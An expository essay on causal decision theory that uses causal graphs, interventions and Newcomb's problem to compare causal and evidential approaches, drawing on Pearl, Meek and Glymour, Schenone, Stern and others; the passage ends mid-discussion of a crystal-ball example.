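# Which causal graph to use in a decision: physical causes, logical dependence and the limits of causal decision theory

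## Causal graphs, interventions and Newcomb's problem

According to causal decision theory (CDT), a rational agent should value an act by what it causes. According to its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), she should value an act by what she would expect on learning that she had done it. The two theories usually recommend the same act. Studying, for example, helps a student pass an exam and is also evidence that the student will pass. The theories can recommend different acts when an act is evidence of something it does not help cause. The best-known example is Newcomb's problem, in which someone has predicted the agent's choice and has already set the rewards based on that prediction.

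Since the 1990s, some causal decision theorists have stated their theory using causal graphs, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others developed for reasoning about cause and effect. The agent draws a diagram of what influences what, treats each of her possible actions as set from outside the diagram, and compares the results. If something else in the world predicts, copies or computes her choice, her answer depends heavily on how she drew the diagram, and decision theorists disagree about what belongs in it.

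### Variables, arrows and the Markov condition

A causal graph is a diagram in which arrows join variables. A variable is anything that can take more than one value, such as whether a window breaks or how much a person earns. An arrow from X to Y means that X influences Y directly, without passing through any other variable in the graph, so adding an intermediate step to the graph makes the influence indirect. X is called a parent of Y, and the variables reachable from X by following arrows are its descendants. No chain of arrows leads back to where it started. Each variable has probabilities for its values, given the values of its parents.

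An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) has just three variables. Cheryl suffers now and then from a potassium deficiency that she cannot feel. The deficiency tends to make her grab a banana on the way to work, and it tends to give her a migraine. Bananas themselves do nothing to cause migraines. With K for the deficiency, B for the banana and M for the migraine, the graph is

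B ← K → M

Cheryl has the deficiency on 20% of days. On those days the chance that she eats a banana is 90%, and so is the chance of a migraine. On all other days each chance is 10%. To find the probability of any complete day, one multiplies one factor for each variable:

P(k, b, m) = P(k) × P(b | k) × P(m | k)

A day with deficiency, banana and migraine thus has probability 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 16%. For a graph of any size, the joint probability is likewise a product, with one factor P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ) for each variable xᵢ. This product is the graph's factorised distribution.

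The recipe assumes the causal Markov condition: given its direct causes, a variable is independent of everything it does not affect. Cheryl's bananas and migraines are correlated, but once we know whether she is deficient, the banana gives no further information about the migraine. On a deficient day, the chance of a migraine is 90% with or without the banana. B and M are independent given K or, in the usual term, K screens off B from M.

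Barnett's thesis on decision theory for artificial agents, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, pairs the Markov condition with a requirement of sufficiency. Roughly, if two variables are correlated and neither influences the other, the graph must contain a common cause of both. Together, the two conditions forbid unexplained correlations. If Cheryl's graph left out K, the common cause of bananas and migraines, the two would be correlated with no arrows connecting them. The graph would be defective and would need K restored.

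### Conditioning and intervening

There are two ways to suppose that Cheryl eats a banana, and the two decision theories disagree about which one she should use.

Conditioning means updating all probabilities after learning that a variable has a certain value. The rule is P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B). Cheryl eats a banana on 26% of days (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), and on 18% of days she both eats one and has the deficiency. A colleague who sees her with a banana should therefore raise the probability of the deficiency from 20% to 18/26, about 69%. The probability of a migraine also rises, from 26% to about 65%. If the colleague had seen her arrive without a banana, the probability of a migraine would have dropped to about 12%. The update goes backwards along the arrow from K to B, and then forwards along the arrow from K to M.

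Intervening means setting a variable from outside. Pearl's notation for it is do(X = x). The operation cuts the arrows into X and leaves the rest of the graph as it was. Suppose that somebody hands Cheryl a banana and makes her eat it, whatever the state of her potassium. Her eating it now tells nobody anything about the deficiency. In the algebra, exactly one factor disappears, the one that described how B normally comes about:

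P(k, m | do(B = 1)) = P(k) × P(m | k)

The probability of a migraine stays at 26%, as it would under do(B = 0). The procedure is the same for a graph with more variables: one deletes the factor for the variable being set and substitutes its new value wherever it appears as a parent of another variable.

An intervention is not an ordinary conditional probability, although the notation makes it look like one. A good record of Cheryl's days is enough to calculate P(M | B), but calculating P(M | do(B)) also requires a causal graph. As Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) point out in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, the do-operation is undefined until someone specifies a graph.

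The probabilities also don't always determine the graph. Cheryl's record fits B ← K → M and the chain B → K → M equally well. In the chain, bananas cause the deficiency and the deficiency causes migraines. In both graphs, B and M are correlated and K screens off one from the other. But no arrow points into B in the chain, so setting B removes no arrows, and do(B = 1) raises the probability of a migraine to 65%, exactly as conditioning does. So two people could agree on every frequency in the record and still disagree about whether Cheryl should eat the banana.

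### The two formulas

Decision theorists on both sides agree that an agent should maximise expected utility, the average value of an act's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. They disagree about which probabilities to use. Here a stands for an act, o for an outcome and U(o) for the outcome's value to the agent.

EDT: EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × U(o)

CDT: EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

Everitt, Leike and Hutter make the difference easier to see by adding a hidden state s, something that the agent cannot observe and that may influence both her act and the outcome. Her act does not influence s. The two probabilities then expand as follows:

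P(o | a) = Σₛ P(o | s, a) × P(s | a)

P(o | do(a)) = Σₛ P(o | s, a) × P(s)

Only the last term differs. An evidential agent, unlike a causal agent, lets the act she is considering change her beliefs about the hidden state. The causal theorist argues that an act under the agent's own control should not change her beliefs about things the act cannot affect. As Everitt and colleagues present the debate, the evidential theorist can reply that if the act is more likely in some hidden states than in others, it is informative about them, regardless of what causes what.

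If a banana is worth 1 unit to Cheryl and a migraine is worth −20, the EDT formula gives about −12 for eating the banana and about −2.4 for abstaining, so she should abstain. The CDT formula gives −4.2 for eating and −5.2 for abstaining, so she should eat it, because she gains a unit of pleasure and eating doesn't affect whether she gets a migraine. Most people who consider the case agree with CDT. Philosophers have built cases with the same structure around smoking and chewing gum, and defenders of EDT have a reply based on what the agent knows about her own inclinations.

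### Newcomb's problem

Intuitions divide much more evenly when the hidden state is somebody's prediction, as in Newcomb's problem. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor forecast her choice and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted one-boxing. The predictor is right 99% of the time, and the agent knows all of this.

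| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), it reached the philosopher Robert Nozick at a cocktail party, through a mutual friend at Princeton. Nozick published it in 1969 as a clash between two principles that had both seemed safe. One is to maximise expected utility, which at the time was calculated with conditional probabilities, as in the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's version of the EDT formula. The other, dominance, is to choose an act that does better than its rival in every possible state of the world. In the table, each payoff in the lower row is $1,000 higher than the one above it.

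CDT grew out of attempts to resolve the clash. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Robert Stalnaker suggested in a 1972 letter that the agent should replace the probability of a state given her act with the probability of a conditional, "if I were to do this, that would be the case". Allan Gibbard and William Harper published a developed version of the idea in 1978 and distinguished causal from evidential theories. In *Causal decision theory*, first published in 1981, Lewis (1988) objected that the older theory recommends "managing the news", or acting to receive good news about matters one cannot control.

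Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper, and Lewis formulated causal decision theory without graphs. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* shows that their formulas agree on the value of every act, provided that there is a definite fact about which outcome each act would lead to and that the outcomes settle everything the agent cares about. Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour proposed in 1994 that the agent treat her act as an intervention in a causal model, and Pearl and others developed the proposal. This is a smaller change than it may seem, because the graphical version keeps the main feature of the earlier ones, which is to hold fixed whatever the choice does not causally influence.

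The evidential calculation measures value in dollars and conditions on the agent's choice. The million is there with probability 0.99 given that she one-boxes and 0.01 given that she two-boxes.

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The expected payoff from one-boxing is $979,000 higher. Barnett notes that, with these sums, one-boxing remains the evidential choice as long as the predictor's reliability is above 50.05%.

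The 99% figure has to hold for each choice separately. It does in Barnett's version of the story, where the predictor has tested a hundred people who took the extra $1,000 and a hundred who refused it, and got one person wrong in each group. An overall success rate of 99% would not be enough, because if 99 people in 100 were two-boxers, a predictor could achieve it by forecasting two-boxing every time. One-boxing would then be no evidence that the million is in the box.

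For the causal calculation, the agent needs only p, her probability that the million is already in the box. Intervening on her act does not change p.

One box: p × $1,000,000

Two boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing has an expected payoff $1,000 higher than one-boxing, whatever the value of p. An agent should therefore take both boxes whether they are nearly sure that the opaque box contains the million or nearly sure that it is empty. This is the dominance argument restated in terms of expected utility.

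### The arrow that the intervention cuts

To see why p stays put, one has to draw the graph. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, begin with the uncontroversial part, which is that the decision and the prediction both influence the payoff. There is no causal arrow from the decision to the prediction, which came earlier. There is none in the other direction, since changing the prediction would not change what the agent does. Yet the two agree 99% of the time, and a causal graph may not leave a correlation like that unexplained. They therefore add a common cause, the agent's predisposition to take one box or two:

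decision ← predisposition → prediction

decision → payoff ← prediction

Setting the decision from outside deletes the factor P(decision | predisposition), which removes the arrow from the predisposition to the decision (the left half of the upper line). Under conditioning, the agent's choice is evidence about her predisposition, and therefore about what the predictor will have forecast. No other route connects her choice to the million. Once the arrow is removed, her choice affects the payoff only directly, and can add only the $1,000 in the transparent box.

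Suppose half of all people are predisposed to one-box, everyone acts on their predisposition, and the predictor reads it correctly 99% of the time. Before an agent chooses, the probability that the million is in the box is 50%. Learning that she one-boxes raises it to 99%. Intervening to make her one-box leaves it at 50%, because the intervention would apply to people with either predisposition, and the predictor has already filled their boxes according to the predisposition it read. The expected value under intervention is therefore $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing.

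Philosophers disagree about whether that is the right comparison. One-boxers count it in their favour that evidential agents nearly always leave with $1 million and causal agents hardly ever do. Two-boxers reply that the money was in place before anyone chose, and that each millionaire left $1,000 behind. In a 2009 survey with 931 responses, cited by Everitt and colleagues, 31.4% of philosophers favoured two-boxing and 21.3% favoured one-boxing.

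The calculation favouring two boxes also rested on two modelling choices that the CDT formula does not require. One was to draw arrows only for physical influence, which produces a physical graph. MacDermott and colleagues also give a simpler network for the same problem, with no predisposition and an arrow straight from the decision to the prediction. It reproduces all the probabilities correctly, but they say that this arrow is not causal. If we nevertheless let an intervention on the decision act through it, the intervention would cut no arrows, the prediction would follow the decision, and the CDT formula would give $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two.

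The other modeling choice was to set the variable "decision". One can keep the same physical graph and set the predisposition instead. The prediction is downstream of the predisposition, so it changes too. With the invented numbers above, being a one-boxer is worth $990,000 and being a two-boxer $11,000. One can reasonably doubt that an agent already standing in front of the boxes can set her predisposition, but the do-operation can be applied to that node as to any other. Functional decision theorists go further and set the output of the computation that produces the choice, a variable that a physical graph does not contain.

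To use the formula P(o | do(a)), an agent therefore has to supply a graph and a node to set. She has to settle what the arrows in the graph stand for and which variable she controls when she decides.

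## Drawing the physical graph and finding the action in it

Written versions of Newcomb's problem come with three or four variables already chosen. An agent facing a real decision must choose the variables herself before she has a graph to intervene on, and then work out which one is her action.

### Choosing the variables

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives some working rules for choosing variables. A variable should stand for something the agent can use to influence the world or something she cares about. It should be clear how to measure and set it. Its values should cover every possibility without overlapping, and no value of one variable should rule out a value of another.

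The last rule is easy to break. *Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) uses the example of the hours that a person spends each day on work, exercise, sleep and everything else. The four numbers must add up to 24, so nobody can add an hour of work without taking it from something else, and "the effect of work on health" means little until one says which hours the work replaces. A graph that treats the person's decision as a common cause, with an arrow to each number, is wrong because it implies that somebody could set all four to seven hours. A graph of Newcomb's problem would have the same fault if it had one variable for taking both boxes and another for taking the transparent box.

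Coarse variables make it hard to say what setting a variable amounts to. Janzing and Garrido Mejia give an example with four fine-grained quantities, in which Y₁ copies X₁ and X₂ copies Y₂:

X₁ → Y₁

X₂ ← Y₂

Let X be the average of X₁ and X₂, and Y the average of Y₁ and Y₂. Raising X by acting on X₁ also raises Y, but raising X by acting on X₂ leaves Y unchanged. Someone who can change only X₂ and Y₂ will conclude that Y causes X. The system is the same in each case, but "raise X" is ambiguous, and even the direction of the arrow between the averages depends on which components one changes.

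The graph also has to be causally sufficient, which means it must include every common cause of its variables but may leave out causes that affect only one of them. Whatever makes Newcomb's predictor wrong 1% of the time can stay out, as long as it has nothing to do with the agent's choice. Schenone (2017), in *Causality*, states a related requirement as a test. If education causes earnings and every other variable in the graph is held fixed by intervention, then seeing that somebody has a degree should lead to the same expectations about their earnings as giving them one. If ability influences both and the graph omits it, the expectations will differ, because a degree that somebody earned is also evidence of ability. Schenone doesn't require the agent to know what every common cause is, and she can add a variable for an unknown influence she suspects.

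### Finding the action

The CDT formula needs a single variable to set. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) criticizes CDT as "underspecified" because it doesn't explain how to get a graph that contains one. An accurate model of a computer making a decision contains transistors, and an accurate model of a person contains neurons. These obey the same physical laws as everything around them, and none of them is marked as the action. Whoever draws the graph has to choose which events to group into a single action variable.

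Often this is easy, and Soares and Fallenstein accept that treating the action as a single unit may be a fine shortcut in practice. They doubt that the simplified model always identifies the best act. One of their cases is an agent that might overheat, and for which some actions take more computation than others. Suppose that a computer can give a rough answer or an exact one, and that working out the exact answer makes it hot:

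answer ← computation → heat

If "answer" is the action, setting it to "exact" cuts the arrow from the computation and leaves the probability of overheating unchanged, so the exact answer seems to add no risk of overheating. A modeller can fix this by setting "computation" instead, so that the heat follows from the choice. But this works only if the graph includes the computation, and a graph that starts from a bare action node leaves it out. Soares and Fallenstein think that graphs can plausibly capture such problems, though they don't find it obvious how.

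Another of their cases is an agent that distributes itself over several machines. Suppose there are three, and a command goes out only if all three agree. The action could be the output of one machine, the three outputs together, or the command. Setting one machine's output to "go" leaves the other two as they were and may achieve nothing, while setting all three sends the command. The physical facts are the same under each description. (Functional decision theorists face a harder version of the problem, since they also need to locate copies of the agent's algorithm in other people's machines.)

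Kenton and colleagues propose testing whether a variable is a decision by changing what its effects would be, in a way the system can learn about, and seeing whether the system's behaviour adapts. Their example is a mouse that can go left or right on an icy floor. It ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so choosing right finds it 70% of the time. If the experimenters start putting the cheese mostly on the left, a mouse that learns will start choosing left, but it will slip as often as before. Its choice is therefore a decision, and its final position is not. As a further check, the experimenters can stop the mouse's choice from affecting where it ends up, after which the mouse should no longer adapt to the cheese's location.

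The test can also place the decision outside the device that seems to be acting. A thermostat is not an agent by this standard, because it will not adapt if somebody rewires the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent.

This partly answers Soares and Fallenstein, but the test only sorts variables already in the graph, so somebody has to propose an action node before an experiment can check it. If the modeller records the mouse's position and leaves out its choice, the test will label the position as the decision. The result also depends on how detailed the graph is. In a common design for learning systems, a "critic" predicts the reward from each possible action and an "actor" uses those predictions to choose. A detailed graph should show two decision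 makers, while a coarser one can accurately show one. Kenton and colleagues warn against a plausible-looking graph in between, which shows only the critic as a decision maker. An analyst who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the system is not trying to influence its reward.

### What the graph describes

One might treat the graph as a map of the universe's causal structure, which the agent can get right or wrong. Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2018) take this view in *A Guiding Principle for Causal Decision Problems*, with a fixed causal model governing the environment. The agent doesn't know the model, so she acts as if her current beliefs about it were true and updates them on the results. In the paper's simulated test, a doctor who knew the arrows but had to learn the probabilities reportedly earned about as much reward as Q-learning, a standard method that learns from rewards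 without a causal model.

A learner like this assumes that its own acts are interventions. If it faced Newcomb's problem repeatedly, it would find the million nearly every time it took one box and hardly ever when it took two. If its graph allowed the choice to affect the contents of the box, it would come to believe that taking one box puts the money there. A two-boxer would say this belief is false and results from treating a predictable choice as an intervention.

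On the other view, the graph belongs to the decision maker. *Subjective Causality in Choice* (2021) models a person who interprets a dataset through her own fixed causal graph and takes the action that then seems best. Two people with the same data but different graphs can each choose sensibly, given their own graph. Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, add that the role of a variable depends on who is deciding. When the Federal Reserve considers changing interest rates, its model should treat the rate as something it can set. A company in the same economy deciding whether to borrow is probably better off treating the rate as given.

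The two views are partly compatible, since an agent can have her own beliefs about an objective structure. They differ on whether there is a fact, independent of anyone's options, about what causes what.

### Causes that depend on the options

Heckerman and Shachter, in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, build the options into the definition of cause. They start with acts, possible states of the world and consequences, where an act and a state together settle the consequence. A variable is responsive to a decision if, in at least one possible state, it would differ between two of the available acts. A set of variables C causes x, relative to the available decisions, if two conditions hold:

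- in every possible state, any two acts that give C the same values also give x the same value
- no smaller part of C would do.

An outcome can respond to an action without being correlated with it. If a gambler bets on a fair coin, her chance of winning is one half whichever side she picks. But if we suppose the coin will land heads, her bet determines whether she wins. The bet is therefore a cause of winning, although the two are statistically independent.

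The same gambler shows how a new option can change the graph. Let "match" mean that the coin agrees with her bet, and "paid" that she collects her winnings. At first, she can only bet on heads or tails. Then we add the option of bribing the cashier to pay her regardless. If the coin lands heads, the results are as follows.

| Act | Match | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| Bet heads, no bribe | yes | yes |
| Bet tails, no bribe | no | no |
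| Bet heads, bribe | yes | yes |
| Bet tails, bribe | no | yes |

If the coin lands tails, the rows for the two bets swap places. Without the bribe, only the first two rows exist, and "match" and "paid" always agree, so any two acts that give one of them the same value also give the other the same value. By the definition, "match" causes "paid" and "paid" causes "match", a loop that no causal graph can contain.

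With the bribe, the second and fourth rows have the same value for "match" and different values for "paid". Match alone therefore no longer accounts for payment, but match and the bribe together do. The first and fourth rows have the same value for "paid" and different values for "match", so payment can't be what causes a match. The loop is gone:

bet → match → paid ← bribe

Heckerman and Shachter think the statement "sex causes breast cancer" can be too vague because it leaves out how the sex would change. In their example, someone could reasonably believe that a person's sex causes breast cancer relative to genetic surgery at conception, but not relative to a sex-change operation at birth.

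Janzing and Garrido Mejia define causal direction in a similar way, and the direction can be the reverse of the physical order of events. At a cigarette machine, inserting money causes a packet to come out. Over a day, however, persuading some smokers not to buy lowers both the number of packets sold and the money taken, while a slight price change alters only the money. If those are the available actions, then by their definition the number of packets sold causes the amount of money taken.

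Heckerman and Shachter's definition implies that a variable which no decision affects is not a cause of anything. An obvious objection is that a gene can cause a disease even if doctors have no way to change it. Heckerman and Shachter reply that the decisions need not be feasible, so we can imagine a gene therapy and call the gene a cause relative to that decision. The objector can keep most ordinary causal claims this way, but has to specify the imagined act for each one.

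Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem can only take one box or two, and the prediction would be the same either way. Relative to these options, the prediction causes nothing, and only her choice causes the payoff. If she could also have trained herself to be a one-boxer before the predictor examined her, the prediction would also cause the payoff.

The difficulty is the supposition that the prediction would be the same either way. Heckerman and Shachter assume that decision makers can easily answer such questions, and report that in their experience people are comfortable doing so, but people disagree about this one. A one-boxer may say that if she had chosen differently, the predictor would have forecast differently. The prediction is then responsive to her choice, and the definition makes her choice a cause of it. The definition turns an agent's beliefs about what would have been different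 into a graph, so it can't settle a dispute about those beliefs.

### A unique graph from preferences

Schenone instead derives the graph from the agent's preferences. The agent first decides, for each variable, whether to set it or leave it to nature, and then bets on the variables she left alone. Her preferences among bets reveal the probabilities she would assign after each intervention.

To find out whether she thinks education directly causes earnings, we fix ability by intervention and compare her bets on earnings when education is set to a college degree with her bets when it is set to a PhD. If her bets differ in any such comparison, we draw an arrow from education to earnings. Repeating this for every ordered pair of variables produces the whole graph.

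Schenone assumes that the agent maximises expected utility after every intervention, that no common causes are missing, and that she considers every combination of values possible. He then proposes three axioms:

- Causes never run in a circle.
- Each cause of a variable carries information about it that its other causes do not, so she would pay at least a little to learn it.
- If neither of two variables causes the other, they are independent given the causes of both.

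He proves that the axioms hold exactly when a causal graph represents her preferences, and that there is only one such graph. Under a fourth axiom, once she knows the values of all of a variable's causes, it does not matter to her whether she observed or set them. Her beliefs after an intervention then agree with Pearl's do-probabilities. Halpern and Piermont later proved a related result for models that connect variables by equations, and identified when the model is unique.

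Uniqueness may seem surprising, since Cheryl's record of bananas and migraines fitted two graphs. Schenone has a similar pair, with A for ability, E for education and L for lifetime earnings:

E ← A → L

E → A → L

In the first, ability leads people to get an education and also raises their earnings. In the second, education creates ability. The probability of a person having ability A and education E is P(A) × P(E | A), but it is equally P(E) × P(A | E). So the two graphs give the same joint distribution:

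P(A) × P(E | A) × P(L | A) = P(E) × P(A | E) × P(L | A)

Intervening on education distinguishes the graphs. It deletes P(E | A) on the left, leaving P(A) × P(L | A), and P(E) on the right, leaving P(A | E) × P(L | A). These products are generally not equal.

Suppose that half of all people have high ability, that 80% of them and 20% of the others go to college, and that 70% of people with high ability and 30% of the rest have high earnings. On either graph, 62% of people with a degree have high earnings, compared with 38% of people without one. On the first graph, a person's chance of high earnings is 50% whether you send them to college or keep them out. On the second, it is 62% if you send them and 38% if you keep them out. A student who wants a degree only for the money should pay for it if the second graph is right, but not if the first one is.

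Schenone can recover a single graph because he starts with both the joint distribution and the agent's bets after each intervention, which already reflect her views about what causes what. In Newcomb's problem, we would ask whether she would bet more on the million after being made to take one box than after being made to take two. Her graph has an arrow from the choice to the prediction only if she says yes, and she can satisfy the axioms with either answer. She may also object to the question. Schenone describes an intervention on education as forcing a man through college whatever his wishes or ability, and an agent making up her own mind in front of the boxes is not obviously being forced in this way.

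## Treating the act as an intervention in the physical graph

Schenone's interventions come from outside the agent, as when somebody forces a man through college. Meek and Glymour propose that an agent's own decision can also be an intervention. If it can, she needs only a graph of physical causes to decide, even when somebody has predicted her choice. Her decision enters the graph from outside, so it is not evidence about anything it doesn't affect.

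### One rule and two views of the act

Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening*, argue that much of the dispute between causal and evidential theorists turns on whether the agent should condition on an event or on an action that brings the event about. In Newcomb's problem, the event is her taking one box or two. The action that brings it about is an extra variable, I, with an arrow into the decision:

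I → decision ← predisposition → prediction

Nothing in the graph influences the intervention variable I, and I can fix the decision by itself. By the causal Markov condition, I is independent of the predisposition and the prediction. Learning that the agent took one box is evidence about her predisposition unless we also learn that I fixed her choice.

Both theorists can now use the EDT formula. Conditioning on the decision favours taking one box, as before, while conditioning on I gives the same result as the causal calculation and favours taking two. The philosopher Reuben Stern has developed and criticised this idea in several papers. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs* (2016), he quotes Meek and Glymour's conclusion that the two sides differ "about whether an action is an intervention".

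The proposal works well in everyday cases. Stern's example is Moriah, who wants yellowish skin for a zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue, so yellowish skin is a sign that a person will be tired. But Moriah's plan has nothing to do with her iron levels, so a graph of physical causes correctly implies that she can colour her skin without expecting to feel tired.

Meek and Glymour treat I as an event with its own probability, whereas Pearl's do(a) is an operation on the graph that makes sense even if no such event ever happens. The difference may be smaller than it looks, since Huber argues in *Intervening is Conditioning* that the probabilities after an intervention can also count as conditional probabilities of a certain kind.

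### Whether the agent is intervening

An agent in Newcomb's problem has good reason to doubt that her decision is an intervention. If interventions settled everyone's decisions, the predictor's forecasts would be unrelated to what people chose. Stern points out in *The Chances of Choices* that the agent knows the predictor is reliable and has no reason to think she is an exception. A two-boxer can reply that a choice is genuine only if nothing else in the graph causes it, and that standards of rationality apply only to genuine choices. On this view, the agent should ask what would be best if she were intervening, however unlikely that is.

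Stern notes in *Decision and Intervention* (2019) that Meek and Glymour take no stand on whether agents should see themselves as intervening. In his dissertation, he argued that agents sometimes should not. Suppose the predictor is right in every possible case, not merely in every case so far. Then no outside cause could separate the decision from the forecast, so there is no intervention I to condition on. The agent still doesn't know what she will do or what the predictor forecast, and she can still deliberate. Stern thinks she should use the evidential calculation and take one box.

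He says the same of a predictor that is right 95% of the time and whose errors have no cause. Taking one box is then worth $950,000 on average, and taking both is worth $51,000. Even if the errors have a cause, that may not help the two-boxer. If the predictor fails only when the air pressure fluctuates, the agent can't make the prediction differ from the choice by deciding differently, because only the weather can do that.

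What if she is unsure whether she is intervening? She might average the two calculations. Let C be her credence that she is intervening and p her probability that the million is in the box. With the 95% predictor:

One box: C × $1,000,000p + (1 − C) × $950,000

Two boxes: C × ($1,000,000p + $1,000) + (1 − C) × $51,000

Two-boxing is better only if C × $1,000 exceeds (1 − C) × $899,000, so she would have to be more than 899/900, or about 99.9%, sure that she was intervening.

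Stern rejects this average because an act can fail to be an intervention in more than one way. Suppose Moriah suspects that an obsession with Halloween is driving her decision, and that the same obsession gets children ostracised at school. She remains certain that her iron levels don't affect her decision. The average would still bring back every correlation with yellowish skin, including the one with fatigue. Stern instead gives her intention its own variable and spreads her credence over graphs that differ about what causes it. Some have an arrow from the obsession to the intention, but none has one from iron deficiency. Moriah then takes into account the evidence about being ostracised and ignores the evidence about fatigue.

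### Averaging over causal hypotheses

An agent can also be unsure about the rest of the graph. If the student who wants a degree only for the money finds his two graphs equally credible, he can average their results. His chance of high earnings is then 56% with college (the average of 50% and 62%) and 44% without it (the average of 50% and 38%).

Stern's dissertation turns this into a general rule:

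EU(a) = Σₖ C(K) × Σₒ Pₖ(o | do(a)) × U(o)

Each K is a causal hypothesis, made up of a graph and a set of objective chances that fit it. C(K) is the agent's credence in K. Stern calls the rule Lewisian because David Lewis also averaged over hypotheses about what depends on what. Lewis's hypotheses were too detailed for any human to hold in mind, whereas Stern's cover only the variables the agent has chosen to model.

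The weights C(K) are unconditional, so they stay the same whichever act she is considering. Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, gives a numerical example of why this matters. Suppose an agent is certain that smoking doesn't cause cancer, that a common cause explains the correlation between them, and that her own decision is an intervention. She is unsure only about the chances, and gives a credence of one half to each of two hypotheses. On the first, the chance that she decides to smoke and the chance that she gets cancer are both 90%. On the second, both are 10%.

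Her decision and the cancer are independent under either hypothesis. They are dependent in her beliefs, though, because deciding to smoke is evidence for the first hypothesis and raises its probability to 90%.

P(cancer | she decides to smoke) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

P(cancer | she decides not to) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

If she follows Meek and Glymour's rule, she may give up a pleasure to avoid a cancer that the pleasure cannot cause. With Stern's fixed weights, the probability of cancer is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 50%, whatever she decides.

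She may be reasonable to treat her decision and the cancer as correlated, even though she is certain of the graph and the Markov condition makes them independent. *The Chances of Choices* gives an example in which similar beliefs are plainly reasonable. Two meteorologists disagree about rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai, which have no causal connection. One puts the chance of each at 80% and the other at 40%, and you think them equally likely to be right. If it rains in New Orleans, you should trust the first forecaster more and raise your probability of bad air in Shanghai from 60% to about 67%. The Markov condition applies to the chances, and a reasonable person's credences can violate it when she doesn't know what the chances are.

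In the same paper, Stern looks for a way to save the original rule. If every hypothesis gives her decision the same chance, the decision can't favour one hypothesis over another. The proof takes one line. Let hypothesis i have weight αᵢ, let c be the chance of the act on every hypothesis, and let Y be something the act doesn't affect:

P(act | Y) = Σᵢ αᵢ c Pᵢ(Y) / Σᵢ αᵢ Pᵢ(Y) = c

The act and Y are therefore also independent in her credences. In the smoking example, if her chance of deciding to smoke were 50% on both hypotheses, the probability of cancer would stay at 50% whatever she decided.

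Stern considers two principles that would guarantee this. Under Chance Transparency, a person making a genuine choice is certain of the chance that she will take each option. Under Chance Indifference, a choice is genuine only if all the options have equal chances. Chance Indifference is hard to believe, because people's upbringing and personality could make some options more likely than others. Stern doesn't insist on it, and he says that if it is false, that could be the start of a new argument against CDT's recommendations. The Lewisian rule requires neither principle, but adopting it means giving up the idea that both camps can share one formula.

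### Evidence about the effects of a choice

Exotic evidence can raise a difficulty within a single causal hypothesis, so averaging over hypotheses doesn't remove it. Stern's *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* gives a case devised by Nevin Climenhaga. A burglar will pick one of 1,000 houses at random tonight and break down the door if it is still standing. An agent looks into an infallible crystal ball and sees that her own front door will be down tomorrow morning. She could kick it down herself. Suppose the kick would cause her $20 worth of pain, a burglary would cost her $10,000, and nothing else could bring down the door.

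kick → door ← burglary

The door is a collider, a variable where two arrows meet. The causes of a collider can be independent until someone learns its value, and then each becomes evidence about the other. If the door is down and she did not kick it, the burglar must have broken it. Treating the kick as an intervention does not remove this dependence, because the intervention is also a cause of the fallen door.

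P(burglary | she intervenes to kick, door down) = 1/1,000

P(burglary | she intervenes not to kick, door down) = 1

On these figures she expects to lose $30 if she kicks the door and $10,000 if she doesn't, so Meek and Glymour's rule recommends kicking it. But kicking the door has no effect on which house the burglar picks, so a causal theorist should see it as managing the news.

Hitchcock (2015), in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, had already extended their approach to crystal balls and time travellers. His method is to set the act first and then condition on the evidence. It suits a case in which smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and an oracle has revealed that the agent's lungs will blacken. If she conditions first and then sets the act to not smoking, her lungs may stay clean, so she seems to have a reason to abstain. If she sets the act first and then conditions,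 her lungs are black either way. Smoking then adds no risk, and she may as well enjoy it, as Stern and Hitchcock think she should. But for the fallen door, the same order gives the figures above, which favour kicking.

Stern's remedy is to treat the evidence as an intervention too. The agent sets the door to "down", which cuts the arrows from both the kick and the burglary. The probability of burglary is then 1 in 1,000 whatever she does, and kicking only adds $20 of pain. In the smoking case, setting the lungs to "black" cuts the arrow from smoking, so she can still smoke. Both results are the ones Stern wants.

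But she learned from the crystal ball only that the door would be down, not that it would be down for reasons unrelated to her and the burglar. Stern agrees that she shouldn't believe the second claim. He still asks her to deliberate as if it were true, because he thinks that a genuine choice must be independent of everything the agent regards as settled. He traces this view to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. He also admits that having to abandon ordinary conditioning may count against CDT.

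The pretence could be expensive. Suppose she is deciding at the same time whether to buy burglary insurance for $500. With the probability of burglary at 1 in 1,000, the insurance seems not worth buying under Stern's procedure. Yet her evidence implies that the burglar is certain to come if she leaves the door alone.

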